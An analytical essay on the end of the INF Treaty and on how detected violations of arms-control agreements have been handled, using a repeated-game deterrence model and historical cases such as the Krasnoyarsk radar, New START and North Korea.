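Russia protested on 7 September, three days after the exercise ended. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that Tomahawks fired from Norway could reach much of European Russia, including Moscow, and that Russia's strategic forces were taking the launch sites and command centres into account when planning strikes. *Russia warns US over missile system deployment in Norway*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the ministry as saying that such deployments "reset to zero" the conditions for talks with Washington on strategic issues. The ministry also called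 American plans to include China in those talks "unrealistic".

A single launcher on a short exercise adds very little to what American ships can already do with Tomahawks from the Norwegian Sea. Russia may have objected mainly to the precedent, since governments that have accepted a launcher for ten days will find it easier to accept one for longer. Russia also can't tell from outside a container whether it holds missiles.

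On 10 November 2026 the Financial Times, citing European diplomats, reported that European countries were ready to discuss limits on missile deployments with Russia (summarised in Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia*, 2026). They also wanted to revive the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory. The diplomats did not expect a breakthrough from the talks then under way in Abu Dhabi between Russia, Ukraine and the United States, but they wanted Europe to be included.

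Nobody had scheduled negotiations on missiles. The Trump administration was trying to persuade Russia to let the Europeans take part, and Fakti.bg's *Financial Times: Europe Ready to Discuss Missile Restrictions with Russia* notes that it was unclear whether Moscow had agreed. Besides the American and Russian missiles that the INF Treaty covered, any talks would have to deal with those that Germany and other European countries were now acquiring.

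### Who gained militarily

The public figures are too incomplete to compare the two sides' forces exactly. Counts of Russian battalions come mainly from leaks and outside estimates, and a launcher's presence on an exercise is little guide to how many missiles are available for it. Even so, the pattern differs between Europe and Asia.

In Europe, Russia has gained more so far. It had 9M729 battalions in the field before the treaty ended, and according to Ukrainian officials it has since fired the missile at Ukraine. It has also put the Oreshnik into production, so Sherman's prediction about follow-on missiles was right. The United States brought launchers to Europe only for exercises and cancelled the one larger deployment it had planned.

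Russia's lead was modest. It could already strike most of Europe from ships and aircraft, and NATO had air- and sea-launched missiles that could hit Russia. Russia also did not rush to expand its 9M729 force after the treaty ended. It had four battalions in 2019, and analysts at the Federation of American Scientists thought in 2025 that it might have added a fifth. The war in Ukraine, in which Russia has used large numbers of missiles, may have influenced what it built as much as the end of the treaty did.

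It is also hard to know what Russia would have done if the United States had stayed in the treaty. A government that had secretly deployed one banned missile might have built another. But Russia could not have fired the Oreshnik in combat, announced its mass production and offered it to Belarus while still claiming to observe the ban. Because the United States left, Russia did not have to choose between fielding the missile openly and claiming to comply.

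The United States can now bring ground-launched missiles within range of China, an option it had not had since 1987. Cotton had wanted the United States to regain its advantage by building a new generation of such weapons, and by 2026 it had at least begun to do so in the Pacific. China lost the benefit of a treaty that had restrained its main rival for three decades without placing any limits on China.

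The European allies lost the most from the treaty's collapse. Merkel complained in 2019 that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed for Europe and left the Europeans "sitting there". Seven years later, they faced more Russian missiles without the American battalion meant to counter them, and Germany was preparing to buy its own Tomahawk launchers. But Russia's gain may not last. If the purchase goes through, Russia will face launchers controlled by a country that had no ground-launched missiles of that range when Russia began testing the 9M729.

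## When the threat of ending an agreement deters cheating

The INF Treaty set no penalties for violations, so under its terms a government that cheated mainly risked the other side abandoning the limits too. Russia took that risk and has so far suffered few consequences, at least in Europe. The same risk can deter a government from cheating if that government values the agreement enough and expects the other side to respond soon.

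### Iklé's question

The classic treatment of the problem is Fred Iklé's *After Detection—What?*, published in Foreign Affairs in 1961. Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was writing mainly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Most of the debate at the time concerned how to detect violations, which he thought left out half the problem. A government considering cheating also considers what will happen if it is caught, and it may go ahead if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A House subcommittee named its July 2014 hearing on Russian violations after the article.

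Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé expected governments to respond weakly. The injured government may have other business with the violator and may not want to jeopardise "long-term policies" over something already done. Economic and political sanctions are hard to sustain, and Iklé thought they would affect a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. He expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". International organisations could help governments keep up the pressure, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. In democracies, voters must also find the evidence authoritative and impartial before they will support penalties.

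That last difficulty had grown by 2001, according to Roberts. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its partners of using chemical and biological weapons, the so-called "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, but failed to convince many of its allies. Roberts thought such episodes had taught the allies to distrust American evidence. He also noticed that governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. Either could explain why many allies hesitated over the 9M729.

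Iklé concluded that political and economic sanctions would need military measures behind them, and he distinguished two kinds. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. They deter poorly, because a violator gains if it escapes detection and may think it loses nothing if it is caught. Iklé called this attitude "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. To make them believable, the injured side must be ready for what he called a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a sharper arms competition. Iklé's earlier memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), made the same distinction.

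The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty was a restorative measure. It freed the United States to build the kind of missile Russia had already built, but imposed no further penalty on Russia. As a general rule, though, "tails we're even" slightly understates what a violator risks, because a violator that valued the agreement loses something when it ends. A simple model helps show when that loss is large enough to deter cheating.

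### The repeated game

Scholars of international relations often use a game called the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. Two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Both cheat if they play only once, but if they keep playing, each also has to consider how the other will react in later rounds.

In an arms agreement, each side receives one of four payoffs in each period, which could be a year:

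- R if both sides comply.
- T if it cheats undetected while the other side complies.
- P if both sides arm.
- S if it complies while the other side cheats.

T is the highest, followed by R, P and S. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a government values the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a benefit in the next period counts for nine-tenths as much as the same benefit now. The detection lag, L, is the number of periods between the start of the cheating and the other side's response.

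Suppose the injured side responds to any violation by abandoning the agreement for good. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this the "grim strategy". A government that complies then receives R in every period, while one that cheats receives T for L periods and P in every period after that.

To compare the two, a government has to weigh the early gain against the later loss. The periods after the response carry a share δ^L of the total weight of the future, and the periods of successful cheating carry the rest. Cheating is therefore worth an average of (1 − δ^L)T + δ^L P per period. The threat deters if that average is no higher than R, which gives the condition:

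δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a government gains in each period by cheating instead of complying. The denominator is what a cheater loses in each period once the other side responds. The threat works best when the loss is much larger than the gain and the other side responds quickly.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. In all three cases T is 5, R is 3 and δ is 0.9.

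| Case | Cheater's payoff after the response | δ^L must be at least | Longest lag at which the threat deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheater badly wants to keep the agreement | 1 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| The cheater hardly minds losing it | 2.8 | 0.91 | None |
| The cheater hardly minds, but also pays a penalty of 2 per period | 0.8 | 0.48 | 7 periods |

In the base case, P is 1 and the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. The threat still deters cheating after six periods, when δ^L is about 0.53, but after seven δ^L is about 0.48 and cheating is worthwhile.

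If P is 2.8, the fraction rises to 2/2.2, or about 0.91. Even a lag of one period is then too long, because δ^L has already dropped to 0.9, slightly below that fraction. A more patient government, with a δ of 0.95, would still comply if it expected a response after one period, but would cheat if it expected the response after two.

A penalty of 2 in every period after the response reduces the cheater's payoff from 2.8 to 0.8. The threat then deters cheating at lags of up to seven periods, one more than in the base case. The penalty doesn't have to involve weapons. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) counts economic sanctions, withheld loans or technology transfers, and exclusion from other agreements as punishments, provided they offset what the violator could gain.

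A fixed lag is a simplification, since a cheater rarely knows when the other side will catch it. Suppose instead that it faces the same chance of detection in every period, and that detection ends the agreement. In the base case, a chance of about 11 per cent per period is enough to deter it. If P is 2.8, even certain detection after one period is not enough, so better satellites and more inspectors could not deter cheating just by finding violations sooner.

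Verification could still help by making cheating less rewarding. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) counts this effect separately from the chance of detection. A government that has to hide weapons may have to build fewer or pay more for each, which reduces T. The need for secrecy may have limited Russia's 9M729 force.

### Deterring a violation and reversing one

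Once a government has cheated, the purpose of threatening to abandon the agreement changes from deterring cheating to getting the cheater to give up what it has built. Suppose the injured side offers to keep the agreement if the cheater returns to compliance. In the base case, accepting is worth 2 more per period to the cheater than refusing, or 20 in total at this discount factor. The cheater should accept unless it would lose more than 20 by destroying its weapons and admitting guilt.

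If P is 2.8, accepting is worth only 0.2 more per period, or 2 in total. That is no more than the cheater gained from one period of undetected cheating, and even a modest cost of dismantling would outweigh it. A government in this position would probably refuse an ultimatum like the American one of December 2018.

An offer to take a violator back also weakens deterrence. A government that expects forgiveness can collect T until the other side objects and then return to R, so it loses nothing by trying. The injured side can avoid this by requiring a penalty as well as renewed compliance. Downs and colleagues argue that the penalty must hurt the violator at least as much as it could gain, an amount that may differ from the harm to the victim. However, a violator facing such a penalty has more reason to keep denying the charge, so a harsh rule may prevent more violations while making it harder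 to end those that still occur.

### How much Russia minded losing the treaty

Russia probably belongs near the second case. Its leaders had complained about the treaty and looked for a way out before the first reported test in 2008. Stephen Rademaker told the House Armed Services Committee that Russia was unlikely to stay in the treaty over the long term.

Russia could have left the treaty at any time with six months' notice, but its decision to stay doesn't show that it valued the treaty. Even a state that would rather have no treaty can do better by staying and cheating first, because it receives T until the other side responds and P afterwards. Staying shows at most that Russia preferred secret cheating to leaving openly. At the hearing, Jim Thomas described this possibility as a "soft exit", in which Russia would slowly undermine the treaty through ambiguous infractions while the United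 States continued to observe it.

The payoff P also depended on what Russia expected the United States to do. P was low for Moscow in the 1980s, when it faced the Pershing II, and much higher by 2008, when the United States had no such missile. The threat of ending the treaty had become much weaker, even though the treaty's text had not changed. Moscow's reaction to the press reports of June 2015 suggests that a credible plan for American deployments could have lowered P again.

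The delay in the American response explains the failure by itself only if Russia gained a good deal from the years of testing, perhaps because testing brought it closer to a finished weapon. The United States withdrew eleven years after the first reported test. If each period is a year, that lag is too long to deter cheating even in the base case. But a missile under test brings little military benefit, and the treaty ended less than three years after Russia moved a battalion to an operational base. In the base case, a lag of three years is short enough to deter.

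This does not prove that Russia's payoffs resembled those in the second case. Downs and colleagues warn that it is very hard to measure what governments want, and anyone free to choose the payoffs can make the model fit an outcome that has already happened. The independent evidence, what Russian officials said they wanted before the dispute began, suggests that they would not have missed the treaty much.

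### Whether the injured side would carry out the threat

A threat to abandon an agreement deters cheating only if the potential cheater believes it. The injured side receives S while it complies alone and P if it abandons the agreement and both sides arm, so carrying out the threat makes sense only if it prefers P to S. The two sides can have different payoffs. If P is 1 and S is 2 for the injured side, it would lose 1 in every period by carrying out its threat. A cheater that knows this can expect to receive T indefinitely.

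Steven Pifer's 2014 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee implied that the United States was in roughly this position. He said that withdrawal would bring "no apparent advantage". The Pentagon had no plans for a missile of the kind the treaty banned and would have had to take the money for one from other programmes, such as missile defence.

The United States also suffered less than its allies from staying in the treaty alone. They had the most reason to want a response, but they could not end the treaty and had little wish to. Jim Cooper, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was amazed that Europeans were not more engaged in the debate.

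Cooper also noticed that Moscow could follow the discussion. He doubted that Russia or China held similar public hearings and thought that this openness, though good for democracy, put the United States at a disadvantage. Russian officials who followed this hearing would have learned that none of the witnesses favoured leaving the treaty immediately.

A government may still carry out a threat that leaves it worse off if it has other agreements to protect. Rademaker warned that Russia would be tempted to break other legal obligations if the United States did not hold it to the INF Treaty. The argument is reasonable, but the benefit of leaving is uncertain and comes later, while the harm is immediate. The United States stayed in the treaty for five more years.

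By 2018 the Pentagon wanted missiles in Asia, so leaving the treaty now offered the United States a benefit unrelated to Russia's cheating. This made the American threat to leave easier to believe but not much more painful for Russia, since missiles near China would do little to punish Moscow. It also gave Russia a reason to doubt that destroying its 9M729 missiles would save the treaty. A threat to abandon an agreement can deter cheating only if the injured side would rather leave than comply alone, but would still rather stay if both sides complied.

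Additional penalties also have to be believable. Moscow had no reason to doubt the weak export controls of 2017, which required almost no sacrifice from Washington. New missiles in Europe would have hurt Russia more, but they would have demanded Iklé's double sacrifice from governments that had shown no sign of accepting it.

### Whether to manage violations or punish them

The model assumes that a government breaks an agreement deliberately because it expects to gain. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that this assumption is usually wrong and that states generally tend to keep their agreements. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and the negotiations can change how they understand those interests. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it routinely, because recalculating whether each rule is worth following would take too much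 time. An official who wants to break the treaty openly has to persuade colleagues who expect to follow it.

They do not claim to have proved this. Nobody can say how often states comply in general, partly because there is no sensible way to count. They ask, for example, how a statistician would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They defend their assumption as more useful than its rival for people who want to improve compliance.

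The Chayeses argue that most breaches come from unclear rules, a state's limited ability to carry them out, or social and economic changes it could not control. Punishment would do little good in such cases. Sanctions are also costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments rarely use them. The Chayeses prefer consultation, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They also think a treaty can work well with an "acceptable" rather than perfect level of compliance.

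Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and that governments rarely enforce treaties, but they deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less than it used to but makes no more mistakes, perhaps because it has chosen easier music. States may likewise comply with most treaties because most require little of them. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

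Cold War arms control offers some support. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers at about the existing level. SALT II, signed in 1979, required some cuts but allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Neither agreement required the superpowers to change their plans much. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious and had many more violations. It let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but both ended up closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Vague wording can explain some of the disputes over the treaty, but it is unlikely to explain a 20 per cent excess.

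The paper illustrates why depth matters with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, a threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end the treaty for ever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model and do not carry over to missiles, but a ban on a whole class of weapon is a demanding agreement.

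Downs later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. This fits the argument, though it doesn't show that penalties caused states to comply. Negotiators may add penalties to demanding agreements because they share Downs's theory, whether or not the penalties work.

From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. New rules from 1978 required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect. Supporters of the Chayeses' approach see this as a success for better rules and more openness. Downs and colleagues agree that openness was critical but point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, which gave shipowners a reason to care about violations that inspectors could find.

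Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and domestic politics have done more to promote cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They also admit that showing the compliance statistics to be misleading does not prove that enforcement works.

Their comment on the INF Treaty has held up. They counted it among the deeper agreements and noted that it seemed to need little enforcement. But they doubted that it was as deep as it looked, because the Soviet political system that had built the missiles no longer existed. If the new government in Moscow had little desire for them, it gave up little by complying. The treaty's good early record was therefore weak evidence that it would hold once a later government wanted the missiles again.

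The INF disputes included both kinds of problem. Russia's complaints about American drones, target missiles and the launchers in Romania concerned the meaning of the rules, and the Chayeses' methods suited them well. But if the American account of the 9M729 tests is right, Russia broke the rules deliberately, and there was no misunderstanding for more consultation to clear up.

A government often has to choose its response before it knows whether a violation was deliberate or an honest mistake. Punishing an honest mistake may wreck an agreement that both sides want, while consulting with a deliberate cheater adds to the detection lag, and each extra period increases the cheater's gain. A deadline for consultations, with a penalty announced in advance, would limit this delay while still allowing for an honest explanation. In the INF dispute, the United States let more than five years of talks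 pass before it set a public deadline.

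## How other detected violations ended

Both sides left the INF Treaty after the United States caught Russia with a banned missile, but one case cannot show whether that is how such disputes usually end. Governments have accused one another of breaking arms agreements since the 1920s, and their disputes have ended in four ways:

- Compliance restored: the violator undoes the violation although it could have refused. It need not admit anything.
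- Violation tolerated: the violator carries on, and the other parties stay in the agreement.
- Agreement abandoned by both: accuser and accused both stop observing the agreement or an essential part of it.
- Violator forced: other states impose compliance through war or through penalties the violator cannot withstand.

The table lists thirteen disputes with these labels. Three of the older ones, over Germany, Iraq and a Soviet radar, come from *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for a hawkish American think tank.

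| Agreement and accused party | Years of the dispute | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles Treaty, Germany | 1919–1935 | Threats of occupation, later concessions | Tolerated |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Soviet Union | 1983–1992 | Diplomatic pressure and a link to a new treaty | Restored |
| SALT II, Soviet Union | 1984–1986 | The United States stopped observing the limits | Abandoned |
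| Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet Union and Russia | 1984–2005 | Protests and site visits | Tolerated |
| UN disarmament resolutions, Iraq | 1991–2003 | Inspections, sanctions, bombing, invasion | Forced |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea | 1992–2003 | Threats, then aid, then sanctions | Mixed: North Korea left, other members stayed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and 2015 nuclear deal, Iran | 2002–2026 | Sanctions, a deal, air strikes, war | Mixed: deal abandoned, force used |
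| START, Russia | 2007 | Special markings for a new missile | Tolerated |
| Conventional forces treaty in Europe, Russia | 2007–2023 | NATO members stopped sharing data | Abandoned |
| INF Treaty, Russia | 2013–2019 | Talks, weak sanctions, withdrawal | Abandoned |
| Open Skies Treaty, Russia | 2017–2021 | American withdrawal | Abandoned by both, other members stayed |
| Montreal Protocol, firms in China | 2018–2019 | Published measurements, Chinese crackdown | Restored |
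| New START, Russia | 2022–2026 | Formal finding, matching restrictions | Abandoned |

The United States observed the SALT II limits, although the treaty never came into force, until Reagan ended that policy in May 1986, citing Soviet violations. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the 1972 ban, and in 2005 the United States still accused Russia of continuing it. Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty in December 2007, after NATO members refused to ratify an updated version while Russian troops stayed in Georgia and Moldova. The United States left the Open Skies treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left in 2021.

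Iraq obstructed the inspections the UN ordered after the 1991 Gulf War, until an American-led invasion ended the dispute in 2003. The occupiers found none of the weapons stockpiles they had expected.

Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002 and led to sanctions and then to the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Iran then cut back its compliance. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in 2026 the United States went to war with Iran.

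### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar inland could also track incoming missiles and guide interceptors to them. Such a radar took five to seven years to build and was too big to hide, so each side expected plenty of warning if the other began preparing a nationwide defence.

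In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, and its receiver building was over 80 metres tall. Analysts thought work had begun in 1981 or 1982. The Soviet Union claimed the radar would track objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed, but it pointed at the horizon and could not detect objects directly overhead.

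The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the site to save money. A legal site at Norilsk, further north, would have required building on permafrost without road or rail links. Two Soviet experts who took part in arms-control policy, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), recalled that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". Former officials said Moscow knew the site broke the treaty but expected Washington to treat this as a technicality.

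The Pentagon suspected that the radar was the beginning of a nationwide defence. However, *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) cites an internal CIA report from 1986 that largely matches the Soviet account. The report concluded that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to be near transport and save money.

American diplomats took the matter to the treaty's commission within months, but the Soviet delegates had no authority to concede anything. Ministers and leaders took over from 1985, and Moscow gradually reduced its demands. It first offered to stop work if the United States stopped modernising two radars in Greenland and England. In October 1987 Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction.

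A month later six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum on what to offer next. According to the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, they suggested, as a last resort, dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Moscow made a similar offer publicly in July 1988. Shevardnadze also proposed turning the site into an international space centre.

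Washington kept insisting on demolition, but its officials looked for ways to make that easier for Moscow to accept. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the Soviet Union might reuse part of its investment and that the two governments could issue a joint statement on the ABM Treaty. In September 1989, Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions.

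Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament the following month and said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. This was hardly credible, since a Central Committee official had written in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty, and Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining memorandum in 1987. Demolition of the radar had begun by May 1990.

### Why Moscow gave way

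The United States never imposed a penalty specifically for the radar. In 1988 the Pentagon wanted to declare the Soviet Union in material breach, but the State Department objected and Reagan never did. He had also weakened his main diplomatic threat by signing the INF Treaty in December 1987 while the radar was still standing. In March of that year, his administration had called compliance an "essential prerequisite" for future agreements.

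The threat was more convincing when it concerned START, the treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. In August 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Gorbachev badly wanted START and also wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, which stood in the way of Reagan's planned missile-defence system, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The radar gave supporters of that system one of their best arguments, that Moscow was already violating the treaty.

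Shevardnadze defended the decision in a speech reported by the Los Angeles Times (1989), saying that by giving up the radar "we are saving the ABM treaty, opening the way to" a strategic arms agreement. Moscow was exchanging an unfinished radar, which had been badly placed to save money, for two treaties it valued far more.

The change of leadership helped, but Gorbachev still bargained over the radar for four years. Koch and colleagues mainly credit constant American pressure at the highest level, while accepting that an older Soviet leadership might have held out longer. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, put more weight on the two governments' shared wish to save arms control. The two explanations are compatible, because American pressure would have achieved little if Moscow had wanted nothing from Washington.

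Podvig and Woolf also stress how clear the evidence was. Anyone with a satellite photograph could see where the radar stood and which way it faced. In September 1987 three members of Congress visited the site, and their party took more than 1,000 photographs. The two governments agreed on the radar's position and disagreed only about its purpose. In the 9M729 case, they never agreed on which missile Russia had flown in the tests.

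The same Soviet leaders were hiding a biological weapons programme in the same years. In October 1989, the month Shevardnadze made his admission about the radar, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that when Shevardnadze met Secretary of State James Baker that August, his talking points read "We have no biological weapons". Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

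Mikhail Gorbachev was a reformer who wanted better relations with the United States, but he did not end the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Its laboratories could pass for civilian ones, and much of the evidence against it came from a defector. The Soviet defence minister also objected that even a limited exchange of information would contradict years of denials. The United States raised the issue quietly and signed START in 1991 without getting a full admission, so the Soviet Union could secure the treaty while still hiding the programme.

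### New START

Russia breached New START by blocking inspections, not by having too many weapons. The treaty came into force in 2011, and in February 2021 the United States and Russia extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia would not let them resume. It formally halted them in August 2022. The treaty's commission had last met in October 2021.

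In January 2023 the State Department reported for the first time that Russia was not complying with New START. Putin suspended Russian participation the next month, giving Western support for Ukraine as his main reason. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June. Both governments said they would respect the treaty's numerical limits, but Wasil and colleagues note that the loss of verification made this hard to confirm. Satellite images can show how many missile silos there are, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

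In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Any limits since then have been informal, so either country can exceed them without breaking a treaty and neither has to let the other inspect its forces.

New START fits the label "abandoned" only loosely. Both sides gave up verification, which was essential to the treaty, but said they would keep to its limits for the three years it had left. The treaty would have expired in 2026 even if Russia had admitted every inspector. The breach did more damage to the chances of a replacement, since Russia rejected further talks as long as the United States supported Ukraine.

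In the late 1980s Washington could put pressure on Moscow by withholding a treaty that Moscow wanted. It had less leverage in 2023, when Russia stopped complying with a treaty that Washington wanted to keep, in protest at US policy on the war in Ukraine. Both governments cared more about that policy than about the treaty. The United States could not have restored inspections without changing the policy, and its matching restrictions did little to make Russia reconsider.

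### North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months' notice ran out.

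The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon in 1994. It then negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the fuel deliveries soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and declared in January 2003 that it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, claiming that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993 and then suspended.

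It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017, despite repeated rounds of UN sanctions.

Washington and Pyongyang both abandoned the Agreed Framework, which was a bargain between the two of them, but only North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty survived because the other members would not have become safer by building their own nuclear weapons in response to one state's cheating, though its survival did not disarm North Korea.

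Koch and colleagues think Kim Jong Il believed his regime's survival was at stake, and that he compromised only temporarily and only under military threat. They criticise Washington for moving from threats to inducements after 1994. But the inducements stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and North Korean artillery within range of Seoul made an attack extremely dangerous. It is doubtful that firmer threats would have achieved more.

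### CFC-11 from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows what can happen when private firms are responsible for a violation. It required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were declaring almost no production. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

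Chinese authorities inspected foam producers and closed illegal workshops. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before the increase, according to measurements published in *Nature* in 2021. No country left the protocol over the emissions.

The firms had broken the ban because CFC-11 was cheap and worked well. Beijing gained little from their savings and had accepted international money to convert the industry to other chemicals, so it had more reason to stop the firms than to defend them once the evidence was public. The evidence was also easy to share because scientists had collected it outside China and could publish their data and methods without exposing intelligence sources.

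### Why there is no reliable count

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how detected violations of arms agreements ended. Koch and colleagues come closest to a structured comparison, asking the same 12 questions about Germany after 1919, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation resolved. They acknowledge that their sample may be skewed because it contains only agreements that somebody broke. They may have skewed it more by choosing only undisputed violations that lasted for years, which left out any that the parties settled quickly.

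Podvig and Woolf compare three US-Russian disputes, which ended in restored compliance, toleration and abandonment, but they call the selection illustrative.

In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) uses a larger dataset, scoring 22 agreements made since the First World War for success. The convention that demilitarised Finland's Åland Islands gets 1, while the Washington Naval Treaty gets 0.4, partly because Italy later went to war with France and Britain. Lippert then looks for combinations of conditions, such as rivalry between great powers or limits on national forces, that go with high or low scores. An agreement can score badly because a war broke out for other reasons, so the scores do not show how its members responded to cheating.

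Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* covers agreements proposed since 1945 and records when states signed them and when they came into force. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) finds that the strongest verification systems had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Baker counts the INF system among them, so a good detection record is weak evidence of what happens after a violation is detected.

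### The disputes that nobody remembers

Any list of well-known cases underrepresents disputes that officials settled quietly. The INF Treaty had several such disputes in its early years. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, recounts that Moscow corrected some initial problems by the end of 1988 without admitting that it had broken the rules. The two sides also settled a dispute over SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had transferred to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

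The Soviet Union committed another breach of the ABM Treaty, which drew less attention than the Krasnoyarsk radar. It moved parts of a missile-defence radar system from a test range to Gomel, where the treaty did not allow them, and had destroyed the equipment by early 1990. Disputes under START went to a commission whose proceedings were confidential.

The United States and Russia resolved one START dispute with paint. The treaty barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, or from renaming the missile to get around that rule. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and called it a new type, the RS-24. According to Podvig and Woolf, this would normally have been a violation, and a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of additional warheads.

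Washington chose not to contest the violation. A new type of missile was supposed to look different from the old one, so in December 2007 the commission agreed that Russia would paint distinctive markings on the launcher and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container. Ford's review of the American compliance reports nevertheless lists strategic arms treaties as the area in which Russia had consistently complied, so the official record can omit a violation that the other side tolerates.

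Governments can privately restore compliance or tolerate a violation, but they can hardly leave a treaty unnoticed. A fuller list would therefore probably contain many more cases where governments restored compliance or tolerated the violation, but few more where they left the treaty. It would still leave out violations that nobody detected.

### Whether abandonment is the usual result

Of the thirteen disputes in the table, five ended in abandonment, three in toleration, two in restored compliance and one in force. The other two, North Korea and Iran, had mixed outcomes. Abandonment is the most common outcome even in this list of mostly famous cases, but it accounts for fewer than half.

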